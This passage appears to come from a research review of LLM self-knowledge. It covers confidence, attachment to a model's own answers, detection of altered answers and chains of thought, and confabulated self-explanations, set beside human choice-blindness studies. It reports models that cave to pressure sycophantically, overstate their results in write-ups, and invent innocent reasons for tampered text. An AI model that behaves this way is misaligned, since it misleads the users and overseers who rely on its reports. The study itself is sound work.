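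| Condition | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with all the facts in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The model kept its answer more often when that answer was visible, but only if the prompt presented it as the model's own. In an easier task, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's correct answer with a wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its original answer, so it was not just copying what it saw.

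Kumaran and colleagues compare this to choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to think better of an option because they chose it. They also connect it to Fleming and Daw's idea that people use their own choices as evidence. But a person's choice is informative because, when they judge it, they lack some of the evidence that led to it. The model could read the question again and compute the same probabilities, so its first answer gave it no new information about the city. Seeing that answer still raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points. Seeing another model's answer made no reliable difference, even though that answer could have been real evidence.

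*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, 2025) also found choice-supportive bias in models. The bias depended greatly on the prompt's wording and may be weaker in larger models, so the result for one small model on latitude questions may not generalise.

Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

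(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

and it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as this rule requires. In the example, a drop that large would bring its confidence down to about 37%, and it would switch. It even tended to switch when the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as 50%, no better than chance, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Advice that agreed with it had roughly the effect it should.

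People usually make the opposite mistake, giving other people's advice too little weight compared with their own opinion, as Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found in 2000. The model therefore resembles people in sticking to its own visible answer, but not in how it responds to criticism. Training incentives could plausibly explain its response to criticism, because a model that learned to concede when challenged would overreact to disagreement but not to agreement. Kumaran and colleagues also suggest training on human preferences as a possible cause.

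### What stated confidence measures

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Calibration alone is not enough to find errors. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers measure how well a model's confidence separates the two as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

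Researchers can measure a model's confidence by looking at the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers or by asking it how sure it is. The probabilities are often too extreme, and developers can correct them by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues used a constant of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B. If one of two options has a raw score 3.3 higher than the other, this correction lowers its probability from 96% to 73%.

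Stated confidence is a poorer guide to errors than corrected probabilities. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared the two in four models without reasoning. Corrected probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80 at separating right from wrong answers, while confidence stated on a scale of labelled categories scored between 0.53 and 0.65. On one set of difficult questions, Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 more than 98% of the time, although none of the four models answered even half of them correctly.

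In a later step, the models saw their answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness. For category ratings, the median difference was 0.13 on the same scale, but for the corrected probabilities it was only about 0.02.

A model that withheld every answer below some level of stated confidence could produce the same gap. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was right. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

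Fleming and Daw's account concerns an estimate of whether a choice was correct. A model's stated confidence seems closer to its readiness to defend the answer. The models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every comparison, so the decision to withhold reflected some ability to detect errors. But someone who treats a stated 95% as the probability that an answer is right is relying on a weaker measure than the decision to withhold.

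### Errors in real work

Much of the work that companies want from models lacks the short, clearly right or wrong answers of laboratory tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

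In another Epoch study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one the models had not seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and the models' write-ups overstated the results.

These findings resemble attachment to one's own answer, but neither study changed who appeared to have written the work. A model may stop at its first attempt because it can't tell that the result is poor, or because its training rewarded finishing. It may prefer its own output because the text is familiar. Wataoka and co-workers, as described by Khullar and colleagues, found that models give higher scores to text with low surprisal, meaning text that is predictable to the model, and a model's own writing generally fits that description. If familiarity is the cause, hiding the author's name will not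 make the review fairer, and developers would do better to use a reviewer from a different family of models.

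## Do models notice when their own answer has been changed?

When Kumaran and colleagues replaced a model's correct answer with a wrong one, the model usually went back to the right answer. It could have done this by working out the answer again from the question, without noticing the replacement. To find out whether a model notices a change, researchers have to ask it about the change or look for some other sign that it noticed. Psychologists have faced the same problem for two decades in experiments on choice blindness, where people often fail to report that someone has swapped their choice for the option they rejected.

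### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. They then showed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to present the rejected face instead. Participants immediately reported only 13% of these swaps, and many explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

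Hall and colleagues later extended the method to moral attitudes by secretly reversing people's answers to a survey. According to Wu (2026) in *Aligning to Illusions*, people immediately noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, and some went on to defend the opposite of their original answers.

An independent repeat of the face experiment found a similar rate of immediate reports. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) tested 32 people in Singapore, who reported 27 of 160 swaps (17%) as they happened. Nobody reported a swap that had not occurred. Twelve people reported at least one swap during the task, and another 12 described the swaps afterwards, when a questionnaire asked whether they had noticed any problems, so 75% mentioned a swap at some point. Some of the later reports may have been guesses,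 as Taya and colleagues point out, but the questionnaire had not yet mentioned swaps.

Forgetting does not seem to explain the effect. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces out of ten and then changed three of each person's ratings by three points. Participants objected to 107 of the 264 changes. When later asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered number only about 3% of the time. They recalled the exact original after 43% of the changes they had let pass and 52% of those they had objected to, not a reliable difference. Some may have rated the faces again instead of remembering, much as a model can recompute an answer, but either way the false rating had not simply replaced the original.

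### Failure to detect or failure to report

A person who says nothing may have missed the swap, or may have noticed it and kept quiet. People who noticed it should show physical signs of surprise and, when asked later, pick out the false trials better than chance. People who missed it should do neither. If people are noticing swaps without reporting them, they should also speak up more often when they have less reason to trust the experimenter.

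In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested these predictions in two computer experiments. Participants chose the more attractive of two pictures on 30 trials. On eight trials, the screen then showed the rejected picture for five seconds before the participant explained the choice. An eye tracker recorded pupil size, which increases with surprise. After the experiment, participants tried to identify the swapped pairs.

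| | Colour photographs | Black-and-white faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps reported at once | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Other trials wrongly picked out | 3% | 9% |
| Sensitivity (d') of the later judgements | 2.7 | 1.2 |

With the photographs, people had clearly registered most of the swaps they did not report. The faces are harder to interpret because people also forgot many swaps they had noticed. They later picked out only 53% of the swaps they had reported aloud. Suppose people remember a noticed swap equally well whether or not they mentioned it, and pick out an unnoticed one only as often as an ordinary trial. Then the share p of unreported swaps that they had noticed satisfies

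0.53p + 0.09(1 − p) = 0.29

which gives a p of about 0.45. On those assumptions, people had noticed nearly half of the swaps they let pass. There were only 68 such trials, so the estimate is rough.

The pupil evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Usable recordings came from 35 people in the first experiment and 21 in the second. Pupils were wider on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, including swapped trials that people had not reported at the time. But in the first experiment, people later identified most of these unreported swaps. Only 16 swaps, from 11 people, were neither reported nor identified later, and these showed no reliable widening. The second experiment did find reliable widening on such swaps. The claim that pupils reveal detection even when people never report a swap therefore depends on the second, smaller experiment.

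People's pupils may also have widened in response to the picture itself, rather than from surprise at the swap. On swapped trials they looked at a picture they had rejected, whereas on ordinary trials they looked at one they had preferred. Showing people some rejected pictures labelled as rejected would test this.

Participants' own reports are better evidence. In the first experiment, before explaining the swaps, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special. Of the 34 whose answers were recorded, 30 mentioned that their selections had changed. Nine of the ten participants who had reported no swaps during the task said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Other participants had assumed that they pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made a mistake.

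These results show that a participant's failure to report a swap is poor evidence that they missed it. They don't show that Johansson's participants noticed most of the swaps, because those participants saw a convincing card trick and reported far fewer. Someone who sees the wrong face on a card that never seemed to leave the table may reasonably conclude that they misremembered. Grassi and colleagues accept that people's reasons for keeping quiet may differ between the two settings.

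*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants saw signs that the experimenter was competent or incompetent. They reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. The failure-to-report explanation predicts this, since a mistake by the experimenter becomes a more plausible reason for the mismatch. But people may also inspect the picture more carefully when they distrust the person showing it. In signal detection terms, the cues could have lowered the criterion for reporting a swap, raised sensitivity to it, or both.

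### Where a model's choice is stored

A person who chooses a face remembers the choice separately from the photograph, whereas a model's choice may exist only in its text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tested this by showing a model ten numbered options and telling it to choose one secretly. Every run had the same text at that point, and therefore the same activations, so no run contained a choice of its own. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the model gave that option about 99.9% of its answer probability.

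If an experimenter replaces the text of a model's answer, the record of what the model chose may be lost too. The original question remains, and so do the activations the model computed before it answered, which may have favoured some answers over others. The model could detect the change by comparing the new text with those activations, or by working out again what it would probably have said.

The human explanations lead to different predictions for a model. If the model doesn't detect a change, neither its activations nor its answers to direct questions should distinguish altered text from unaltered text. If it detects the change but doesn't report it, both should. A rival explanation for detection is that altered text often looks odd to any reader. In that case, a model that didn't write the text should detect the change just as well.

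### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu ran a choice blindness experiment on people and a related one on models. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses, the kind of judgement that developers use to train chat models. Four times per person, the next page showed the rejected response under a heading that labelled it as their choice. People did not report 91% of these 200 swaps.

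Their explanations suggest that many still remembered their original choice. In 69 of the 200 cases, the reasons matched the response the person had chosen, although the page showed the other one. In 42 cases they matched the response on the page, and in 71 they were too vague to tell. In the remaining 18, the person openly reported a swap. Wu treats the 69 cases as implicit detection, but a person could write down remembered reasons without comparing them with the page or noticing a mismatch.

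The 15 models chose between the same kinds of responses and explained their choices. In the next message, the experimenter calmly told each model that it had made the opposite choice. For example, if a model had chosen B, the experimenter said it had preferred A and asked what made A stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Models were more likely to accept it when their original preference had been weak.

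In another version, the model's first reply gave its choice without reasons. Acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the 15 models, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance fell in one model, and six almost always rejected the statement with or without the reasons. The abstract's claim that removing the reasoning causes blindness "to surge from near-zero to over 50%" describes DeepSeek-R1, not the group.

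Wu concludes that models detect the false statement by shallow text matching instead of genuine self-monitoring. The experiment allows text matching because a model's choice stayed in its context, even when it was a single letter. This makes it a poor equivalent of Wu's human experiment, in which participants could no longer see their choice and had to remember it. A closer human comparison would be telling people that they had chosen A while they held a sheet on which they had written B. The models that went along with the false statement still had their original choice in context, so they may have been deferring to the user.

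Explicit pressure had a much greater effect. Here the experimenter correctly stated which response the model had chosen, but called the other one much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Across the 13 models that received the correct version of this test, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. This measures sycophancy rather than detection, because the experimenter didn't misrepresent the model's earlier choice. It does show that a model can retrieve its choice accurately and still abandon it one message later.

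### Rewriting the model's answer

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about everyday preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions on which a model made the same choice across seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice, presenting it as the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or a complete earlier reply. After the model continued from this text, they asked it whether any of the text attributed to it had come from someone else.

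Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the reversed texts, depending on where they appeared, and never reported a change where there was none. This is the pattern of a very cautious observer that detects more than it reports. With the most helpful prompting, it identified 95% of the cases in which its reasoning had been altered. But warning models in advance also increased their false alarms, so some of the gain from prompting may come from models being more willing to report a change.

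Opus 4.5 also often returned to its usual preference without identifying the change. When the inserted text was a complete earlier reply, it did this 28% of the time, and it identified the change but still went along with it only 4% of the time. Reverting without identifying the change resembles the behaviour of people who gave reasons for their original choice while looking at the wrong response. Either covert detection or a stable preference could cause it. A model that prefers indie games will tend to say so when asked, whatever the earlier reply says and whoever wrote it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues also favour the stable-preference explanation, because the direction of the inserted preference strongly affected whether models reverted. Attributing the same text to a different assistant would test this further. If the model reverted just as often, the reversions could be explained without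 assuming that it detected anything about its own text.

### Swapping words as the model writes

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested a cruder change. While a model answered a simple factual question, software replaced every "the" in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli tested 19 open models on 100 questions and 101 replacements. Three of these models also judged the replies, deciding by majority vote whether the model had remarked on the odd word and whether it had said that a word had been substituted.

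All 19 models became less certain of their next words after a swap. Over the next eight tokens, average surprisal was between 0.06 and 0.54 nats higher than in an unaltered answer to the same question. The models always wrote their most probable token, so higher surprisal means that they gave their top token a lower probability.

Models with larger rises in surprisal did not consistently comment more on the odd word. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest rise but commented on the word in only 13% of replies. Qwen2.5-14B commented on it in 46% of replies, although its surprisal rose by only 0.18 nats. Overall, fewer than 0.1% of replies mentioned a substitution. Most replies became repetitive or incoherent, or kept returning to the odd word.

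When models did explain the word, they usually gave an innocent cause. One called it a typo in the user's question, and another apologised and said it had meant to write something else. Gemma 3 27B said it had been "trying to be playful". Some of Grassi and colleagues' participants also blamed themselves, saying they had pressed the wrong key. A typo is a reasonable guess for a model, because nobody had told it that tampering was possible and its training text contains many more typos than secret substitutions. Gemma's explanation is different because it claims an intention behind a word the model did not choose.

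Explicit reports were very rare partly because the software also replaced "the" in the model's attempts to explain what had happened. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, wrote "Lantern is replaced with lantern" because the swap had also changed the word it was trying to name. A fairer test would stop the substitutions after a few words and then ask the model about them.

The rise in surprisal cannot yet be treated as a sign of covert detection, like the pupil response, because replacing "the" with "canoe" would make the next word harder to predict for almost any model, including one that had not written the sentence. The experiment needs a second model that receives the same altered text and has its surprisal measured in the same way. Only a larger rise in the model that wrote the answer would suggest that it was comparing the text with something of its own. Cetoli also compared the tokens after each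 swap with the average for the whole unaltered answer, not with the same position in it, so part of the rise may reflect where in the answer the swaps occurred.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) comes closest to this control. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. The researchers measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. Because each model was both author and outside reader, the result can't be due to one model writing more predictable text. The difference in entropy was close to zero in models with about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

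Models therefore process their own writing differently from an outsider's. But the experiment used complete answers, which differ in style and content throughout, so it does not show whether a model is more surprised than an outsider by a single changed word in its own text.

### Altered reasoning

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, included a comparison with outside readers, though they measured reports instead of surprisal. They gave four open reasoning models completed chains of thought, half of which they had altered, and asked whether someone had modified the text. Some alterations were drastic, such as deleting the second half or replacing the whole chain with another model's.

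Even when the researchers warned the models that their reasoning might have been changed, the models were usually only modestly more accurate than chance at detecting it, and often not reliably so. Without a warning, they performed at chance. They did best when the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest. When told that such a sentence was in their reasoning on a set of exam questions, they located it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. They almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step.

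The models were about as good at detecting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own. None of the differences on the main set of questions was statistically significant. This favours the rival explanation, that models notice text that would look odd to any reader. A sentence about the rainforest in the middle of a geometry problem looks odd whoever wrote the rest, while a good paraphrase does not. The result provides no evidence that the models had privileged access to their own reasoning.

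The low accuracy is harder to interpret. Half the chains were altered, so a model could score close to 50% either by guessing or by being very cautious about reporting changes, and only the hit and false-alarm rates would distinguish the two. Accuracy alone shows that these models seldom report changes to their reasoning correctly, but not that they fail to detect them. Napa and colleagues also could not test the strongest commercial models, because the developers do not let outsiders supply the models' reasoning.

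In research on faithfulness, experimenters often edit a model's chain of thought to see if its answer changes. A model that recognised the edit might respond to the tampering instead of to the content of the reasoning. On this evidence, unprompted recognition is rare in open models, but Opus 4.5's results suggest that it may not be rare in every model.

### Putting a word in the model's mouth

An experiment by Lindsey goes beyond what an outside reader could infer from the text. Lindsey showed a Claude model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident.

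That answer alone is weak evidence of self-monitoring, since anyone reading the exchange could see that "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey therefore used concept injection to add the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the forced reply. With the injection, the model more often accepted the word as intentional, and even made up a reason for it. The visible text was the same in both conditions, so a reader would have had no reason to judge them differently.

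Lindsey ran several checks on 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting a different word's pattern did not have the same effect, so the model was not just responding to being disturbed. Injecting the matching pattern after the forced reply also did not produce the effect. The model could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection had not erased what it read. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect, but many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

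The result is good evidence that the model's judgement depends on activations from before its reply. It's less clear that those activations represent an intention to say "bread". The injection may have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a sensible association when the model later judged its reply. The model's ability to copy the sentence doesn't rule this out, because a model can repeat words correctly while treating them as if they were about something else.

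Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar dependence in Llama 3.1 70B without injecting a concept. They asked it to think of a food and began its answer with "Haggis is". The model correctly reported that someone else had supplied the beginning. They then replaced its stored activations for the prompt with those from a prompt that asked it to describe haggis. Across five topics, this lowered the probability of reporting an inserted beginning from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the other. The replacement worked even when the model had already finished its answer, which suggests that the model makes the comparison only when it has to report. The model could be comparing the answer with a stored plan or just with the question, because the replacement changed its record of both.

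The same experiment also separated reporting from surprise. The researchers split the replacement's effect on the activations into a part along the directions that track surprise and uncertainty, and the remainder. The first part did not change the model's verdict, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. So, at least in this model, a rise in surprisal after a swapped word would not show that the model had the information needed to report the swap and withheld it.

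## Do models invent reasons for what they did?

When experimenters tampered with their answers, some models blamed typos for words that software had swapped in, and some people defended choices they had never made. Psychologists have also studied how well people explain ordinary choices, and they disagree about how much people know about their own reasons.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had any influence.

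In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight tests of this kind, memorising the relevant pair raised the frequency of the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

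Nisbett and Wilson took these results as evidence that people explain their responses using shared theories about plausible causes, not by observing the real ones. People would credit a fine knit for their preference among stockings, for example, because position on a table doesn't seem like a plausible reason. On this view, people are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one, but someone who only hears a description of the situation should be right just as often.

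Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a job applicant's file in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant and reported how each detail had affected their judgements. Observers predicted the effects from one-line descriptions of the details, without seeing the file.

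| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The participants were accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose predictions correlated 0.98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. The standard for privileged access in models is much the same. The study's correlations are rough because each covers only five details.

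Confabulation is easier to prove in people whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed such a patient a snow scene that only the right half could see and a chicken's claw that only the left half could. The patient's left hand, which the right half controls, picked out a picture of a shovel. The patient explained that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. The left half, which controlled speech, had no information about the snow, so the patient gave a plausible reason instead. The case shows what people may do when the information is missing, but not how often it is missing in people with intact brains.

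### When people can say why

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller's 1978 objection that Nisbett and Wilson measured effects on groups, which do not reveal whose choice changed. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 40 shoppers in 100 chose the right-hand pair and that 25 would have chosen it if position had no effect. Position may then have changed the choice of only 15 of the 40, and the other 25 were right to deny that it influenced them. But since nearly everyone denied it, some shoppers must have been wrong.

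*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to cover. The argument has some merit, because a shopper could correctly report that one pair seemed smoother without knowing that its position had made it seem so.

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report information they are attending to, most directly while they are still doing the task. If an experimenter asks for reasons, or for a general account of many trials, people may never have attended to the information needed to answer. They then have to infer an answer, which is how the paper explains the inaccurate reports in earlier research. Ericsson and Simon also give more weight to specific reports. Someone who agrees that they solved a problem using subgoals may be guessing, but a guess is less likely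 to produce particular subgoals that fit the other evidence.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found that people could report more than Nisbett and Wilson's account allows. In three of their five studies, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each with nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. They then stated how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used shortcuts such as considering only one attribute. Morris and colleagues estimated the actual weights and shortcuts from the choices.

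The correlation between stated and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Between 35% and 47% of people described their combination of shortcuts entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

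In the other two studies, observers saw all of another person's choices and earned a bonus for inferring the weights accurately. Their average correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers therefore knew something that observers did not infer from the same choices. Most experts did not expect participants to be this accurate. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average prediction was 0.44. Individual participants ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and their ratings of how well they understood themselves did not predict their accuracy.

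These results fit Ericsson and Simon's conditions. The participants had the attributes in front of them and were told from the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nobody asked them about an influence like position, which they would have had no reason to consider. People may well be able to report how much weight they gave things they deliberately compared and still be wrong about influences that never occurred to them.

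### Two predictions for models

If models explain themselves the way Nisbett and Wilson describe, their explanations should match what an outsider would guess and be right only when the outsider is right. An accurate report of something an outsider could not work out would refute this. Ericsson and Simon's account suggests that models should also report content (the information they used) better than process (how that information led to the answer). That prediction would be wrong if models described the process accurately but misreported the information.

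Imitation also predicts that a model's explanation will match the outsider's guess, because people in the training text explain themselves with the same common theories. Such a match is therefore evidence of neither introspection nor a human-like mechanism. Rereading the prompt could also explain accurate reports of content, because the prompt contains much of the information that a model uses.

### Adding one way and describing another

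*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the total, while another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the usual school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

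Lindsey and colleagues traced such routes by training a more readable network to imitate the model, then tested their findings by intervening on the model itself. In one test, described by Šekrst and Geld, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Replacing its internal representation of Texas with one of California changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento. The readable network is only a substitute and could be misleading, but this test changed the original model's answer.

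The model describes its addition the way an outsider would guess it was done. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn for itself how to do the arithmetic internally. This imitation explanation does not depend on comparing the model with people.

The example does not closely resemble human confabulation. Morris and colleagues mention the steps of mental arithmetic as something people can report. A person who adds 36 and 59 by carrying has to keep the 1 in mind, and so attends to it. The model computed its answer without writing any intermediate steps. If it had written out the carrying first, the same description might have been accurate.

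### Stating learned preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found that models could report something that common theories do not supply. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary decision-makers. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height. Each attribute a had a random weight w between −100 and +100, and Macbeth chose the flat with the higher score:

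score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

The training examples contained the choices but never the weights. The researchers then asked each model to imagine being Macbeth and state how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They compared its answers with weights estimated from new choices it made in separate conversations.

| Correlation of stated weights with those the trained model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
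|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models served as the outsider and could do little better than guess, because the weights were random. The trained models' accuracy therefore did not come from general ideas about what people want in a flat. For the further training, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. That improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because an outsider could guess many of those preferences.

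Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected, since training on choices might also have taught them to give matching descriptions. The role-play suggests that the models may also have learned facts about Macbeth, as a reader of the same choices could, and reported those facts. To test this, researchers could train a model to predict Macbeth's choices as an onlooker and see whether it states the weights equally well. The outsider in this experiment also had less information than the observers in Morris and colleagues' studies, who saw all the choices. A fairer comparison would use another model that had read the training examples.

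The result does not fit well with the idea that models report content better than process, since the weight given to each piece of information is part of the process. Models also often fail to mention a planted hint that changed their answer, even though the hint is content in the prompt. But the hint experiments examined what models mention without being asked, whereas Plunkett and colleagues asked about the weights directly. To compare the two kinds of report fairly, researchers would need to ask the same model about the same decisions, covering both what information it used and how much each piece mattered.

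### Reports that follow the wording

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested reports of a current state rather than a past choice. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. They also had to rate their distress from 1 (at ease) to 7 with each action. One of their tools was described as clearing away strain and restoring a neutral state, but using it did not make the task possible.

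The models' ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after they used the relief tool, and by less after they used a neutral tool for checking the system's status. The relief tool's description mattered most, because ratings fell by 1.29 points even when the tool returned a neutral message. In two of the four models, the effect remained even with an instruction to ignore such wording and rate only progress on the task.

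Anyone who read the tool's description would expect relief, so the ratings match an outsider's guess. The average fall may exaggerate the effect, however, because the description told the models to use the tool when they noticed strain, and they may have done so when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. That would not easily explain why ratings were lower over the whole session when the relief tool was available. Szeider also points out that the wording may have altered some internal state, which the models then reported accurately. In either case, the ratings are a poor guide to progress on the task.

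### Explaining a mistake after learning the answer

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) had six models match three exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. In most versions of the task, Lee then revealed who wrote each answer and asked the models to explain their original choices.

DeepSeek V4's explanations sounded the most contrite. Of the 114, 108 began by thanking the user and 68 mentioned stereotypes or stereotyping. When the prompt gave no hint of where the texts came from, DeepSeek matched only 23% of them correctly, compared with 33% for guessing, and its average confidence was 88%. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly and mentioned stereotypes in 18 of 96 explanations. DeepSeek's greater number of mistakes does not account for the difference in tone, because GPT-4o matched only 25%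 correctly and mentioned stereotypes in just 2 of 114 explanations.

DeepSeek's diagnosis may well be correct, since the model assigned the formal answer to an adult in 38 of 42 trials. But anyone who knew the true ages and the wrong guesses could have written the same explanation. Lee calls the explanations non-corrective, although the experiment did not test whether they improved later judgements. Each session was separate, so a model could not apply what it had written to another attempt. A proper test would use more than three texts and set a new matching task in the same conversation, after the explanation.

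*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports a related mismatch in two technical tasks, optimising a compiler and tuning the settings of a machine-learning system. When models could observe little of what determined the results, their changes often worked for reasons other than the ones they gave. When they could observe more, they often diagnosed a problem correctly but failed to fix it. The models were explaining an outside system, so their wrong explanations show a poor understanding of that system, not a failure of introspection.

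### Naming a state without explaining it

Researchers can also try to read a model's activations without relying on the model's own explanation. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which use two adapted copies of a model. One copy turns a set of activations into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a reconstruction close to the original activations.

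Šekrst and Geld argue that such a description can identify a state without explaining what it does. In their example, a description contains words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", along with the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone might be enough to rebuild the activations, in which case the claim could be false without making the reconstruction worse.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results give this argument some support. When they removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions, the reconstruction worsened more for true claims than for false ones, and more for false claims related to the text than for unrelated ones. False claims that are close to the truth therefore seem to help the reconstruction somewhat, although the results were noisy. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training.

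The descriptions are still useful despite this argument, because researchers can test them by intervention. In one test, a description suggested that the model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the word to "mouse" and altered the activations to match, the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The description supplied the content of the state, but the researchers needed the intervention to show that the state affected the output, which a good reconstruction could not show.

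### How an explanation can predict without introspection

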